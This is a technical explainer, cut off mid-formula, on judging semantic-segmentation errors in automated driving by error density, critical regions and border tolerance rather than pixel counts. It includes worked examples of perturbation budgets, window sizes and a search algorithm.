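# Judging segmentation errors under input perturbation by their effect on driving safety

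## How driving systems label images and how the errors are counted

Semantic segmentation is the task of assigning one class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. In an automated vehicle, a neural network does this for the camera images, and the path-planning software can use the labels to locate the road and whatever is on it. Every network mislabels some pixels even on an ordinary dry day, and more when fog, darkness, sensor noise or a deliberate attack changes the image. Most of these mistakes probably make no difference to the driving, such as a few wrong pixels in the sky or a car outline that is slightly too wide. Others could make the software miss a pedestrian. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) proposed judging errors by how densely they cluster and where in the image they fall, since a plain count treats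 every wrong pixel as equally bad.

### What the labels are for

The network computes one score per class for each pixel and labels the pixel with the highest-scoring class. These labels do not separate objects of the same class, so two pedestrians walking side by side can come out as a single patch of "person". *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a large general-purpose vision network, uses this difference to distinguish segmentation from object detection.

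*AD-SAM* (2025), which adapts a general segmentation model to street scenes, lists road surfaces, vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists among the things a driving system labels this way. Cheng and colleagues point to two uses: finding free space (road surface that nothing occupies) and finding the edge of the road. In their survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) link the drivable area to local planning and collision avoidance, and the road edge to the limit that the vehicle must not cross. Errors in either direction can therefore be dangerous. If the network labels a person as road, the planner treats the place where they are standing as free space. The vehicle may also brake unnecessarily if the network labels road as a person, which could endanger the driver behind.

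Segmentation need not be the vehicle's only source of this information. Cheng and colleagues note that it adds a second kind of algorithm to the same camera, so an object detector running alongside may catch what the segmentation misses. An image-shaped map of labels is also only one possible output. Zhao and colleagues describe such maps as easy to train but awkward for a planner, because they depend on the camera's viewpoint and need further processing. They report a shift towards top-down maps in metres and towards road edges drawn as lines. A count of wrong pixels in the image does not carry over directly to a top-down map, because a pixel near the horizon covers far more road than one just in front of the bonnet.

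### Ground truth, and how far people agree on it

Testers count errors by comparing a system's labels with labels they take as correct, called the ground truth. For street scenes, the standard source of ground truth is Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes how it was made. The team recorded in 50 cities, mostly in Germany, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators drew detailed outlines on 5,000 images and rough ones on another 20,000. A detailed image took more than an hour and a half on average, including quality control. The annotators used 30 classes, and the benchmark scores 19 of them. Where they could not tell what a pixel showed, they marked it "void", and void pixels do not count in the score.

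Human labels are not exact either. Cordts and colleagues had two different annotators label each of 30 images. The two versions agreed on 96% of the pixels, or 98% after leaving out every pixel that either person had marked void. A Cityscapes image measures 2048 × 1024 pixels, about 2.1 million, so a 2% disagreement is about 40,000 pixels per image. A network that matched the ground truth on 98% of the pixels would do about as well as a second annotator, and to match all of them it would have to reproduce one person's choices about details such as where a hedge ends.

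### Pixel accuracy and IoU

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted class matches the ground truth. The other common score is intersection over union, or IoU, which testers compute separately for each class:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

For the class "car", true positives (TP) is the number of car pixels that the network labels as car, false positives (FP) is the number of other pixels that it labels as car, and false negatives (FN) is the number of car pixels that it labels as something else. The intersection over union (IoU) of a class is TP / (TP + FP + FN), and the mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

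Take an image of 25 pixels, with R for road, C for car and P for person:

```
ground truth        prediction

R R R R R           R R R R R
R C C C R           R C C C C
R C C C R           R C C C R
R R R R P           R R R R R
R R R R P           R R R R R
```

The predicted car is one pixel too large, and the person is missing. Pixel accuracy is still high, at 88%, because only three of the 25 pixels are wrong. The IoUs are 6/7 for car (86%), 16/19 for road (84%) and 0/2 for person (0%), which average to an mIoU of 57%.

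The mIoU drops so far here because every class has the same weight, however few pixels it covers. But missing a small object can still have little effect on the score, because the Cityscapes benchmark adds up the three counts over the whole test set before dividing. Suppose a second image shows another person close to the camera, covering 98 pixels, all labelled correctly. Over both images, the IoU for "person" is 98/100, or 98%, even though the network missed one of the two people.

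Cordts and colleagues measured this bias towards large objects. They shrank the ground truth, enlarged it again, and scored the result as if a network had produced it. After shrinking by a factor of 8, the mIoU was still 90.7%, while a variant of the score that gives extra weight to the pixels of small objects fell to 82.8%. At a factor of 32, the two figures were 75.4% and 53.7%. Small objects vanish first, so the weighted score falls much further. The comparison is a little rough because the variant covers only classes with countable objects, such as people and vehicles. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found the same weakness in tests with manipulated images. They recommend also computing the mIoU for each image and then averaging, which keeps a good result on a large object in one image from hiding errors on a small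 object in another.

Cordts and colleagues found that labeling each pixel position with its most common class, regardless of the image, scores about 10% mIoU on Cityscapes. The best network in their 2016 comparison reached 67.1%. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026), a paper on segmentation from a handful of examples, lists 86.7% for a system built on DINOv3. That system's backbone has seven billion parameters, which is a lot to run in a car, and wrong pixels still make up an average of 13% of each class's union.

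There is little reason to expect a different standard score to be better at picking out the dangerous errors. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers 76 segmentation models, reports that mIoU, pixel accuracy and per-class accuracy correlate strongly with one another on both clean and altered images. That justifies using only one of them to rank networks. But all three are sums over pixels, so their agreement is not evidence that any of them tracks danger.

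### Two families of perturbation

A perturbation is any change to the input image. Adversarial perturbations are changes that someone computes to make the network fail, often with full knowledge of its weights. Natural perturbations come from the weather, the light, the lens or the sensor.

Researchers limit the size of an adversarial perturbation with a norm, a single number that measures how large a change is. A colour image is a list of values, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each usually between 0 and 255. Subtracting the original image from the altered one gives a list of changes, δ. The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If 100 values each change by 8, the L-infinity norm is 8 and the L2 norm is 80. If only one value changes, by 80, both norms are 80. An L-infinity limit permits faint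 changes across the whole image but no strong change to any value, while an L2 limit permits strong changes to a few values.

A test's perturbation budget is the largest norm it allows. Halmosi and colleagues describe an L-infinity budget of 8/255 as general practice. They rescale the values from 0–255 to 0–1, so 8/255 (about 0.031) equals eight steps on the original scale. A mid-grey pixel with the value 128 in each colour can therefore change to anything between 120 and 136. The attacker may change all of an image's values at once, about 6.3 million in a full-size Cityscapes image.

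People often call such changes invisible, which is only roughly right. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017), an early study of the subject, tested L-infinity budgets from a quarter of a step to 32 steps. It reports that the changes become visible at about 4 steps and are conspicuous at 32. At 8 steps, a person who looked closely might notice something but would have no doubt about what the picture shows.

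L2 budgets are harder to interpret, because their effect depends on the number of pixels and on whether the values run to 1 or to 255. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* lists an L2 budget of 64. On the 0–255 scale, that would be enough to change 4,096 values by one step each, or one value by 64 steps. Spread over a larger image, the same budget allows a smaller change to each pixel, so an L2 figure is close to meaningless without the image size and the scale.

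Testers mostly grade natural perturbations by severity. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* applies fifteen artificial corruptions to ordinary images, including three kinds of sensor-like noise, four kinds of blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and damage from image compression. It also uses ACDC, a collection of real photographs of scenes like those in Cityscapes, taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

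Norms are a poor way to measure natural changes such as low sun and fog. If low sun brightens a whole frame by 30/255, the change is almost four times a budget of 8/255, although a human driver would see the same street. Fog also isn't optimised against a particular network, so a test in fog gives the error rate for the fog in the test images, whereas an adversarial test is an attempt to find the worst case within the budget.

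### The pixel-level robustness measure

Cheng and colleagues turn that worst case into a score. Let S be the set of pixels that the network labels correctly in the unchanged image, and let P be the set of pixels that it labels wrongly once someone has added δ. For a budget Δ, the perturbation robustness metric is

$$\mathrm{prm}_\Delta = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \Delta} \frac{|S \cap P|}{|S|}$$

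The measure is the largest share of correctly labelled pixels that a perturbation within the budget can turn wrong. In the grid above, S contains 22 pixels. If the worst permitted perturbation turns 11 of them wrong, the measure is 0.5. A high value is bad, despite the name. The calculation excludes pixels that were wrong before the perturbation, so the measure counts only the errors that the perturbation adds. The definition also works with the L2 norm.

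The measure is hard to compute because the perturbation δ has to be the same for the whole image. Cheng and colleagues also define, for each pixel, the smallest perturbation that changes its label. Counting the correct pixels for which this perturbation falls within the budget gives only an upper limit on the measure, because the change that flips one pixel may conflict with the change that flips its neighbour. An actual attack gives a lower limit, because a better attack might do more damage. This lower limit can be far below the true value. Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on every image, kept the most damaging result each time, and found most of the leading models far more sensitive than earlier tests had suggested.

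### Five wrong pixels

Even an exact value of the measure would leave out where the wrong pixels lie and whether they cluster, which matters a good deal on the road. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of three images, each with five wrong pixels. The pixels are scattered in one image, clustered away from the vehicle's path in another, and clustered in the stretch of road the vehicle is about to enter in the third.

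Pixel accuracy is the same in all three cases, and would be 99.9998% on a full-size Cityscapes image. The IoU is also the same if the network confuses the same classes each time, and if a perturbation caused the errors, they add the same amount to the robustness measure. But Cheng and colleagues rank the cluster in the path as the most dangerous, followed by the cluster elsewhere and then the scattered pixels. They reason that adjacent wrong pixels correspond to a larger patch of the real world, which might be big enough to hide an object or look like one, and that a mistake in the path ahead leaves little time to recover.

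This argument rests on an example, with no driving experiment behind it. Five pixels out of two million are tiny even as a solid block, so the drawing is best read as a diagram of much larger errors. The ranking by place is also less secure than the ranking by clustering, because a child on the pavement can step off the kerb into the vehicle's path. Neither objection undermines the main point, which is that the number of wrong pixels cannot measure danger if errors with the same count can differ in danger.

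Cheng and colleagues observe that if safety required every pixel to be correct, nobody could ever produce evidence that a segmentation network is safe, because none is perfect. Even a careful annotator's labels would fail that test when checked against another's. Some wrong pixels therefore have to be acceptable, and the proposal is to limit error density, the share of wrong pixels in any sufficiently large patch of the image. To justify such a limit, a tester needs good reasons for deciding which errors can be neglected.

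## The safety principles behind an error-density limit

Cheng and colleagues give three reasons for ignoring a wrong pixel, and each leads to one setting of their test. The error may be too small to matter at its distance, so the test has a minimum size. It may lie on the outline of an object, where the planner leaves some room anyway, so the test has a border tolerance. Or it may lie in a part of the image that has little to do with where the vehicle is going, so the test has a critical region. The test also needs a density threshold, which does not follow from any of these reasons.

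### Reasons for neglecting an error

The argument about size is a matter of camera geometry. Suppose a camera has 1,080 rows of pixels and its view is 10 m high at a distance of 50 m. One pixel then covers 10 m ÷ 1,080, or 0.93 cm, of whatever stands 50 m away. At 25 m the view is only half as high, so a pixel covers 0.46 cm. For any distance z in metres, the size of one pixel on this camera is

$$s(z) = \frac{10\ \text{m}}{1080} \cdot \frac{z}{50}$$

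If the safety specification excludes objects under a centimetre, a single wrong pixel is harmless out to 50 m. The same reasoning applied to small clusters of wrong pixels gives the smallest relevant window, k_safe, which is the side, in pixels, of the smallest square whose content could be a hazard at a specified distance D. Cheng and colleagues define D as the longest distance at which a wrong decision may affect safety, for example the distance at which the vehicle has to identify every pedestrian. Nearer objects look larger, so a window that is small enough at 50 m is also small enough at 10 m, where 20 pixels cover less than 4 cm. Beyond D the window is too large. A car at 130 km/h covers 50 m in 1.4 seconds, so a motorway system with this camera would need a larger D and a smaller window.

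The test tolerates errors of about one pixel in outlines, because even human annotators cannot place outlines exactly. The planner also keeps a safety buffer of extra clearance around every object it perceives, so the vehicle still clears the real object if the buffer is larger than the error in the outline. A wrong pixel therefore does not count if it lies on an edge in the ground truth and its predicted class occurs in the 3-by-3 patch around it. For example, a pixel on the edge between a car and the road may be classified as road, but not as sky.

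The last reason is location. Cheng and colleagues rank errors in the vehicle's path as the most dangerous, so they ask the tester to define a critical region of the image in which errors weigh more. Their pass-or-fail test is cruder because it excludes every error outside that region. They allow this only if the safety principles specify that errors there never affect safety, which is a strong claim to make about any part of a street scene.

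### The density test and its settings

Once the tester has removed the errors outside the critical region and on the borders, a window of k by k pixels moves across the image. The error density of a window W is the share of its pixels that are still wrong:

$$\rho(W) = \frac{\text{number of wrong pixels in } W}{k^2}$$

The density threshold, α, is the error density at or above which a window counts as unsafe. An image passes if ρ(W) is below α for every position of every window with k ≥ k_safe. The larger windows need checking because an image can pass at one window size and fail at a larger one. (In their prose, Cheng and colleagues call a density "larger than" α unsafe, but their algorithm already rejects a density equal to it.)

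For a demonstration on Cityscapes images, they set k_safe to 20 and α to 0.5. Their critical region is at the bottom centre of the image and covers 70% of its height and 60% of its width, or 42% of its area. They chose these values to show how the test works and did not derive them from a hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong on the road and how badly.

Of these settings, k_safe is the easiest to compare with real objects. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) tests methods for detecting lost cargo and other small obstacles on the road, and cites a report of 25,000 crashes a year in the United States due to road debris. Its results provisionally exclude some very flat objects, lower than 5 cm, as non-hazardous, though it notes that an object's material also affects how hazardous it is. On the camera with 0.93 cm pixels, 5 cm at 50 m is 5.4 pixels, so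 k_safe would be 6. Twenty pixels correspond to 18.5 cm, which is much higher than a brick lying in the road.

Whether a segmentation passes also depends on α. At α = 0.5, a 20-pixel window fails once 200 of its 400 pixels are wrong, so a solid block of 14 by 14 wrong pixels (196) passes and a block of 15 by 15 (225) fails. A 28-pixel window with α = 0.25 would fail at 196 wrong pixels. The two pairs of settings are therefore nearly equivalent for a compact block of errors, and a tester who changes either the window size or α has to reconsider the other.

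α = 0.5 can naturally be read as a majority-vote threshold, although Cheng and colleagues do not offer this reading. If a patch of the image shows a single class and fewer than half of its pixels are wrong, a majority vote among the pixels still gives the right class. The value would then suit a planner that uses such a vote to decide what occupies each patch. A planner that brakes for a dozen obstacle pixels would need a much lower threshold.

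### How large is a 20-pixel window?

The size of 20 pixels in metres depends partly on the image resolution, which Cheng and colleagues do not state for their demonstration. They write that they closely followed a tutorial for the programming library TensorFlow, *Image segmentation*, which shrinks every photograph to 128 by 128 pixels before training. If they kept this step and the camera had the view in their own example, a pixel would cover 7.8 cm at a distance of 50 m, and a 20-pixel window would span 1.56 m.

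Cameras also differ. Pinggera and colleagues used one with a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so a pixel covers 50 m ÷ 2,300, or 2.2 cm, at 50 m. Its images are the same size as those in Cityscapes, but its view at that distance is 22 m high instead of 10 m. The table compares the three cases. The last two columns give the share of a 20-pixel window that an object fills if the network misses it entirely, before any border tolerance. These shares follow from the pixel sizes and do not appear in the sources.

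| Image | One pixel at 50 m | 20 pixels at 50 m | Post, 9 cm wide | Adult, 50 cm wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 10 m high, 1,080 rows | 0.93 cm | 18.5 cm | 49% | 100% |
| Camera of Pinggera and colleagues, 1,024 rows | 2.2 cm | 43 cm | 21% | 100% |
| View 10 m high, 128 rows | 7.8 cm | 1.56 m | 6% | 32% |

With 128 rows, the network could miss an adult at 50 m completely and the image would still pass at α = 0.5. The adult would be only 6.4 pixels wide and would have to come within about 32 m to fill half the window's width. Squeezing a Cityscapes image, which is twice as wide as it is high, into a square would make this worse by halving the adult's width in pixels.

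The demonstration may well have used larger images, but the two settings are hard to judge without the resolution and the camera's angle of view. Depending on these, the same settings can describe a test that catches any missed pedestrian at 50 m or one that catches none. It would be simpler to state the window's size in centimetres at a given distance.

### Thin objects

Even with 1,080 rows, the network can miss some objects entirely without the image failing. Cheng and colleagues do not give an example, but one can be calculated from their numbers. A post 9 cm wide at 50 m is 9.7 pixels wide. However tall it is, it fills at most 49% of a 20-pixel window, just under the threshold, and even less of a larger window. The image can therefore pass even if the network labels the whole post as road.

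On an actual pixel grid, the post would cover nine or ten of the window's 20 columns, and ten would be exactly 50%. The border tolerance widens the margin by removing the outermost column on each side, which leaves at most eight columns, or 40% of the window.

In a footnote, Cheng and colleagues suggest windows of other shapes, such as k by 4k, for thin objects like pedestrians. To help with the post, the window has to be narrower, not just taller. The post still fills 49% of a window 20 pixels wide and 80 tall, because the window is too wide. A window 10 pixels wide and 40 tall has the same area as the original square, and the eight remaining columns of the post fill 80% of it.

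But if the post lies flat across the road, it takes up only eight of that window's 40 rows, or 20%, so the tester needs a second window, 40 wide and 10 tall. Long, low objects do turn up in practice. In one scene from Pinggera and colleagues, every method they compared missed a square timber on the road because of its low profile.

A 10-by-10-pixel window would catch the post in either position. It would also reject every image with a solid cluster of 50 wrong pixels, which at 50 m is a patch about 6.5 cm across. The 10-by-40 window rejects an image only when 200 pixels within the window are wrong, so it catches thin objects with fewer false alarms from small blobs. Rectangular windows are a good fix if the tester sets the short side from the narrowest object that matters and uses both orientations.

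### What a safety buffer can cover

A planner's safety buffer is usually much wider than one pixel, but a border tolerance that wide makes sense only if the network has detected the rest of the object. The planner can't put a buffer around an object the network has missed. Suppose the planner keeps 30 cm clear around every object. At 50 m, where each pixel covers 0.93 cm, a matching tolerance would ignore 32 pixels on each side of an edge. An adult 50 cm wide is only 54 pixels wide at that distance, so the tester would ignore every wrong pixel on that person, even if the network had missed them altogether.

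The 3-by-3 rule avoids the problem because it is so narrow, at least when the images are large. An object two pixels wide is all border. At 50 m, such an object is less than 2 cm wide in an image with 1,080 rows, but can be up to 16 cm wide in one with 128 rows. Such small errors affect small objects more than large ones. When Cordts and colleagues shrank the ground truth by a factor of only 2, the IoU hardly changed, but the score weighted towards small objects clearly dropped.

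The density threshold also tolerates some error at borders. If the network draws the straight side of a car too far in, the wrong pixels form a vertical strip. The test passes nine wrong columns out of 20, and the border rule removes one more, so the car can appear ten pixels too narrow on that side, or about 9 cm at 50 m. A 30 cm buffer easily covers that, so the test is, if anything, stricter about outlines than it needs to be.

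If the network misses a 9 cm post, it also leaves a strip of wrong pixels about 9 cm wide. Counting wrong pixels in a window cannot distinguish this error from a car segmented 9 cm too narrow, and the buffer only helps with the car. To tell the two apart, the tester has to check how much of each object the network found.

Some of the same researchers later applied this approach to object detectors that place a three-dimensional box around each object. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats errors in the outline as asymmetric. In its example, two predicted boxes for a truck ahead are equally far off by the standard measures, but one leaves the near end of the truck uncovered, so the planner may overestimate the room it has. The researchers require the predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle and to be no farther away than the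 object. A box that is too large only reduces the free space.

They measure coverage as the area that the prediction and the object share, divided by the area of the object:

$$\mathrm{IoGT} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap G)}{\text{area}(G)}$$

P is the predicted box and G is the true one, both projected onto the image. The same ratio would work for segmented objects if the ground truth separates them. A 1.8 m wide car predicted 9 cm too narrow would score 95%, and a missed post would score 0.

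Liao and colleagues used driving simulations to measure how well several detection scores correlate with the collision rate. The correlation was 0.806 for the standard nuScenes score and 0.925 for the average of that score and their coverage and distance measure. Their measure alone reached only 0.814, hardly better than the standard score, so the gain came from combining the two. These results are for boxes and do not test the 3-by-3 pixel rule, but they support the idea that the direction of an outline error matters. The pixel rule ignores direction, since at the edge it treats a car pixel that becomes road and a road pixel that becomes car as equally acceptable.

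### Scattered errors and harmless confusions

A limit on error density allows many errors if they are spread evenly. If right and wrong pixels alternate as on a chessboard, and the same four wrong pixels are corrected in every 20 by 20 tile, then every 20 by 20 window contains exactly 196 wrong pixels, or 49%. Larger windows also stay below half. A full-size Cityscapes image with this pattern passes with about a million wrong pixels and a pixel accuracy of 51%.

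A network is unlikely to produce such a pattern in ordinary use, because neighbouring pixels mostly get the same label. The pattern might even be harmless for a planner that takes a majority vote over each patch, but any other planner could detect obstacles all over an empty road. A second, lower threshold for large windows, for example 0.1 for windows of 200 pixels, would catch the pattern, but it would also need to be justified.

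Treating all confusions alike causes the opposite problem. If the network labels a large bus as a truck, the windows that lie inside it have an error density of 100% and the image fails, although the vehicle would have to avoid the obstacle either way. Cheng and colleagues use equal weights to keep their framework general, and invite others to make some confusions count for more. The error density then becomes

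$$\rho_w(W) = \frac{1}{k^2} \sum_{p \in W} w(\text{true class of } p,\ \text{predicted class of } p)$$

where the weight w is 0 for a correct pixel. With a weight of 0.2 for confusing a bus with a truck, the mislabelled bus has a density of 20% and passes. With a weight of 2 for labelling an obstacle as road, the eight remaining columns of the missed post count as 80%, so the image fails even with the square window. *IDD-AW* (2023), a benchmark for driving in unstructured traffic and bad weather, applies a similar idea to mIoU, with penalties that depend on how the confused classes are related.

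However, when the network makes a car too narrow and labels the missing strip as road, a weight of 2 also makes that strip count double. This reduces the outline tolerance at 50 m from about 9 cm to less than 5 cm, so more images fail because of errors that the buffer would have covered.

### A fixed region and a moving cyclist

Cheng and colleagues base their case for a critical region on the vehicle's planned path, but their demonstration uses the same rectangle in every image. In an image 2,048 pixels wide, the rectangle leaves out about 410 columns on each side. With the camera that Pinggera and colleagues used, it would reach 2.7 m to each side at a distance of 10 m, so a pedestrian waiting at the kerb 3 m to the side would be outside it.

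Someone on a collision course can even stay outside the critical region almost until the impact. Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 30 km/h while a child cycles out of a side street at 10 km/h, at a right angle to the car. If they are going to collide, the child's distance to the side is always a third of the distance ahead, so the child stays in the same place in the image and only gets larger. On this camera, that place is 767 pixels from the centre line, between the edge of the critical region at 614 pixels and the edge of the image at 1,024. The child is therefore visible the whole time, but the test does not count any wrong pixels on them.

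The region has to include both the planned path and the places from which other road users could reach it in time. Restricting the region to the path would be closer to the original argument, but it would also leave out the child, who is not on the path yet. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the wider kind of filter for 3D detectors, based on reachable sets, which are the positions a road user could get to within certain limits on their motion.

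The paper's measure of braking effort rated between 70% and 84% of the objects that the detectors missed on the nuScenes validation data as safe, which supports the idea that most errors do not matter. Among the missed cars that it rated critical, however, roughly 90% were off the vehicle's own path. The measure ignores lanes, so these can include oncoming cars that would have passed safely in the next lane. It is unclear how many of these misses were dangerous, so the 90% figure is weaker evidence against a narrow region than it first appears.

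The region also does not need a hard edge. *What Does Really Count* (Breitenstein, 2023) proposes an IoU that accounts for each pixel's relevance to the driving task. Weighting error density by relevance would be closer to the principle as Cheng and colleagues word it, under which errors in the region count for more but errors elsewhere can still count.

If the region follows the planned path, errors in the labels under test can move it, because the planner may rely partly on those labels. If the network labels a closed lane as free road, for example, the plan and the region may both move into that lane. A tester with recorded data can avoid this by using the path the vehicle actually took or one planned from the ground truth. Ground truth is not available in a moving car. Cheng and colleagues suggest that labels derived from other sensors could replace it when their metrics run as a monitor,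 but those labels would contain errors of their own.

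## Computing the error density, with and without a perturbation

An image fails the density test if the error density reaches α in any window of at least k_safe by k_safe pixels. Checking this directly requires counting errors in squares of every size at every position. Cheng and colleagues give an algorithm that produces the same result by counting at only a few sizes. They also suggest applying the test to perturbed images but don't give the formulas.

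### Clearing the tolerated errors

The algorithm starts from a map that marks every pixel as correct or wrong. It changes the wrong pixels outside the critical region to correct, then does the same for the border errors that the 3-by-3 rule tolerates. Void pixels have no true class, so a tester has to mark them as correct too. The algorithm then counts the remaining wrong pixels in each window. In one drawing by Cheng and colleagues, a 5-by-5 window contains eight wrong pixels, a density of 32%, so the image fails at α = 0.2.

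Cleared pixels still count towards the k² pixels of a window, which weakens the test at the edge of the critical region. Suppose the network misses an object 20 pixels wide, with only nine of its columns inside the region. A 20 × 20 window can then contain at most 9 × 20 = 180 errors, or 45% of its pixels, so the image passes at α = 0.5 however tall the object is. Extending the region by the width of one window on each side would fix this.

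### Why one window size is not enough

It would be convenient to scan the image once with a window of side k_safe and stop there. Cheng and colleagues show with a counter-example that this can miss a failure. In their case the highest density is 1/4 for 2-by-2 windows and 4/9 for 3-by-3 windows, so with α = 0.4 the image passes at the smaller size and fails at the larger one. Four errors in the corners of a 3-by-3 square (X for wrong) produce exactly these densities:

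```
X . X
. . .
X . X
```

Each 2-by-2 window contains one corner, and the 3-by-3 window contains all four.

The same thing can happen at the demonstration's settings, k_safe = 20 and α = 0.5. If four solid blocks of 14 by 14 wrong pixels are arranged in a square with six-pixel gaps, no 20-pixel window contains more than 196 errors out of 400, or 49%, but a 34-pixel window around all four blocks contains 784 out of 1,156, or 68%. At 50 m, where a pixel covers 0.93 cm, the larger window is 31 cm across, and a scan using only 20-pixel windows would not flag it.

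If every 20-pixel window passes, so does every 40-pixel window, because it splits into four 20-pixel squares that are each less than half wrong. The same is true of every larger multiple of 20, so only the sizes in between need checking.

### Skipping sizes without missing a failure

A Cityscapes image has 1,024 rows, which allows 1,005 window sizes from 20 pixels upwards. The algorithm works from large windows to small ones and uses each count to skip sizes that cannot fail. Cheng and colleagues formally prove only that this search terminates, but the proof that it misses no failing size is short.

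Suppose the search has counted all windows of side k and found at most C errors in any of them, with C/k² below α. Any smaller window, of side x, lies inside some window of side k. It therefore contains at most C errors, and its density is at most C/x². This is below α whenever x is greater than √(C/α), so no size between that value and k can fail. The next size to count is

$$k_{\text{next}} = \left\lfloor \sqrt{C/\alpha} \right\rfloor$$

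where the brackets mean rounding down. Since C/k² is below α, √(C/α) is less than k, so the size drops by at least one pixel each time. The search ends either when it finds a window at or above α (unsafe) or when the next size falls below k_safe (safe). By then it has counted or ruled out every size from k_safe upwards, and a verdict of "unsafe" always rests on an actual window. The result is therefore the same as if the tester had tried every size.

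The proof needs a starting size large enough to cover every case. The pseudocode starts the search at "the length of the image", which should be the shorter side for a rectangular image because no larger square fits. Starting with the total number of errors in the image also works. The same argument holds for tall or wide rectangular windows if their proportions stay fixed, but each shape and orientation needs its own search.

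In Cheng and colleagues' example, α is 0.5 and the image contains 10,000 errors. A window of side 142 has 20,164 pixels, so its error density would be just below 0.5 even if it contained all the errors. The first size to count is therefore 141. They suppose that no window of this size contains more than 1,000 errors, which rules out sizes of 45 and above. The last two rows of the table continue the search with invented counts of 300 and 180.

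| Window side | Most errors in any window | Highest density | Sizes that cannot fail | Next size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 10,000 | – | 142 and above | 141 |
| 141 | 1,000 | 5.0% | 45 to 141 | 44 |
| 44 | 300 | 15.5% | 25 to 44 | 24 |
| 24 | 180 | 31.3% | 19 to 24 | 18 |

Since 18 is below k_safe = 20, the search ends after four passes and the image is safe. If some 24×24-pixel window had contained 288 errors, exactly half of its pixels, the search would have stopped there and returned "unsafe".

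A 141-pixel window fits into a full-size Cityscapes image at about 1.7 million positions, but a table of running totals makes it fast to count the errors in each one. For every point in the image, the table holds the number of errors above and to the left of it. The count in any window can be computed from the values at its four corners, so a large window takes no longer than a small one.

The time saved by skipping depends on the image. If errors fill 49% of every window, each pass lowers the size by only about 1%, and the search takes a few hundred passes. In ordinary images, most of the road is segmented correctly, so the search is more likely to take only a handful of passes.

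### Two graded scores

A pass-or-fail result does not distinguish an image that just fails from one with half the road mislabelled, so Cheng and colleagues suggest two scores. One is the side length of the largest window that fails. The search finds this window without extra work because it tries sizes from large to small and skips only those that cannot fail.

The other score is the highest error density in any window of side k_safe or more. To find it, the search has to continue after the first failure. The search can still skip sizes if the tester first counts the errors in the windows of side k_safe, then uses the highest density found there in place of α and raises it whenever a denser window is found.

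The density and size scores measure different things, so it would make sense to report both. A solid block of 20 by 20 wrong pixels and one of 100 by 100 both have a highest density of 100%, but their largest failing windows at α = 0.5 are 28 and 141 pixels wide. If the 10,000 errors of the larger block were spread evenly over a 141-pixel square, the largest failing window would still be 141 pixels wide, but the highest density would be little more than 50%. Only the density score can also grade images that pass.

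Cheng and colleagues also consider using a graded score to train the network. The score would need some adaptation, because a count of wrong pixels changes in jumps and training requires a quantity that changes smoothly. Liao and colleagues later did something similar for three-dimensional boxes, with a training objective that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the vehicle.

### The two-image demonstration

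To try out the test, Cheng and colleagues trained a fairly small segmentation network on Cityscapes. Its first half, MobileNetV2, had already been trained on a large collection of general photographs, and its second half turns the extracted features into a map of labels. They present results for two images. The network labelled 86% of the pixels correctly in the first, which the test rated unsafe, and 84% in the second, which the test rated safe.

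This shows that an image with higher pixel accuracy can fail the density test while one with lower accuracy passes. That isn't surprising, because many errors that lower pixel accuracy don't count against an image in the density test. The critical region covers only 42% of the image, so all of the wrong pixels in the second image (16%) could have been outside it. The two accuracies also differ by only two percentage points, so pixel accuracy hardly ranked one image above the other in the first place.

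Two images are too few to show how often such disagreements occur, but running the test on a few hundred images would show this with little effort. The harder problem is that nobody checked independently which of the two images was more dangerous, so the demonstration assumes that the density test's result is correct, which is the claim in question.

*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023), a paper on simulating perception errors, calls an error critical if it leads to unsafe driving and negligible otherwise. To apply this criterion, a tester would have to feed the segmentations made with and without the perturbation to a planner and compare what the vehicle does. The result might depend on the planner, since Piazzoni and colleagues argue that no perception metric carries over easily to every driving policy.

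Comparing the density test with human judgement would be an easier check. Fezza (2025), in *Fault Detection Metrics in Image Segmentation Neural Networks*, collected faulty segmentations of Cityscapes scenes and labelled each one by hand as critical or not. The faults were in the network's stored weights rather than in the images, but the labels could still be used to check whether the density test identifies the outputs that a person would consider critical. Fezza reports that the usual thresholds on pixel accuracy and mIoU sometimes fail to identify them. Fezza's own score, which uses features such as the area and position of the segments, agreed with the hand labels in nearly 99% of cases. That figure may overstate how well the score works, because the faults changed one of the most significant bits of a weight, and such damage is probably easy to spot.

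A third check needs no data. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) recommends writing the safety goal in formal logic and trying to deduce it, which exposes metrics, such as IoU, that may have the wrong relation to safety. Suppose the goal is that the planner receives information about every object at least 5 cm wide within 50 m. At the demonstration's settings, this goal does not follow from "every window is below α", because the network can miss a 9 cm post and still pass. The verdict "safe" therefore means only that no window reached the threshold.

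### The acceptance rule under perturbation

Cheng and colleagues describe the extension to perturbed images in a few sentences. A perturbation adds errors and so raises the error density, but a tester can ignore those errors as long as the density stays below the threshold. The formulas below are one way to make this precise and do not come from their paper.

Let E(δ) be the set of pixels that are still wrong, after clearing, when the network labels the image with the perturbation δ added. E(0) is the same set for the unchanged image. The highest density under δ is

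$$\rho_{\max}(\delta) = \max_{k \ge k_{\text{safe}}} \; \max_{W \text{ of side } k} \frac{|E(\delta) \cap W|}{k^2}$$

For adversarial perturbations with a budget Δ, the image passes if even the worst permitted perturbation keeps the density below α:

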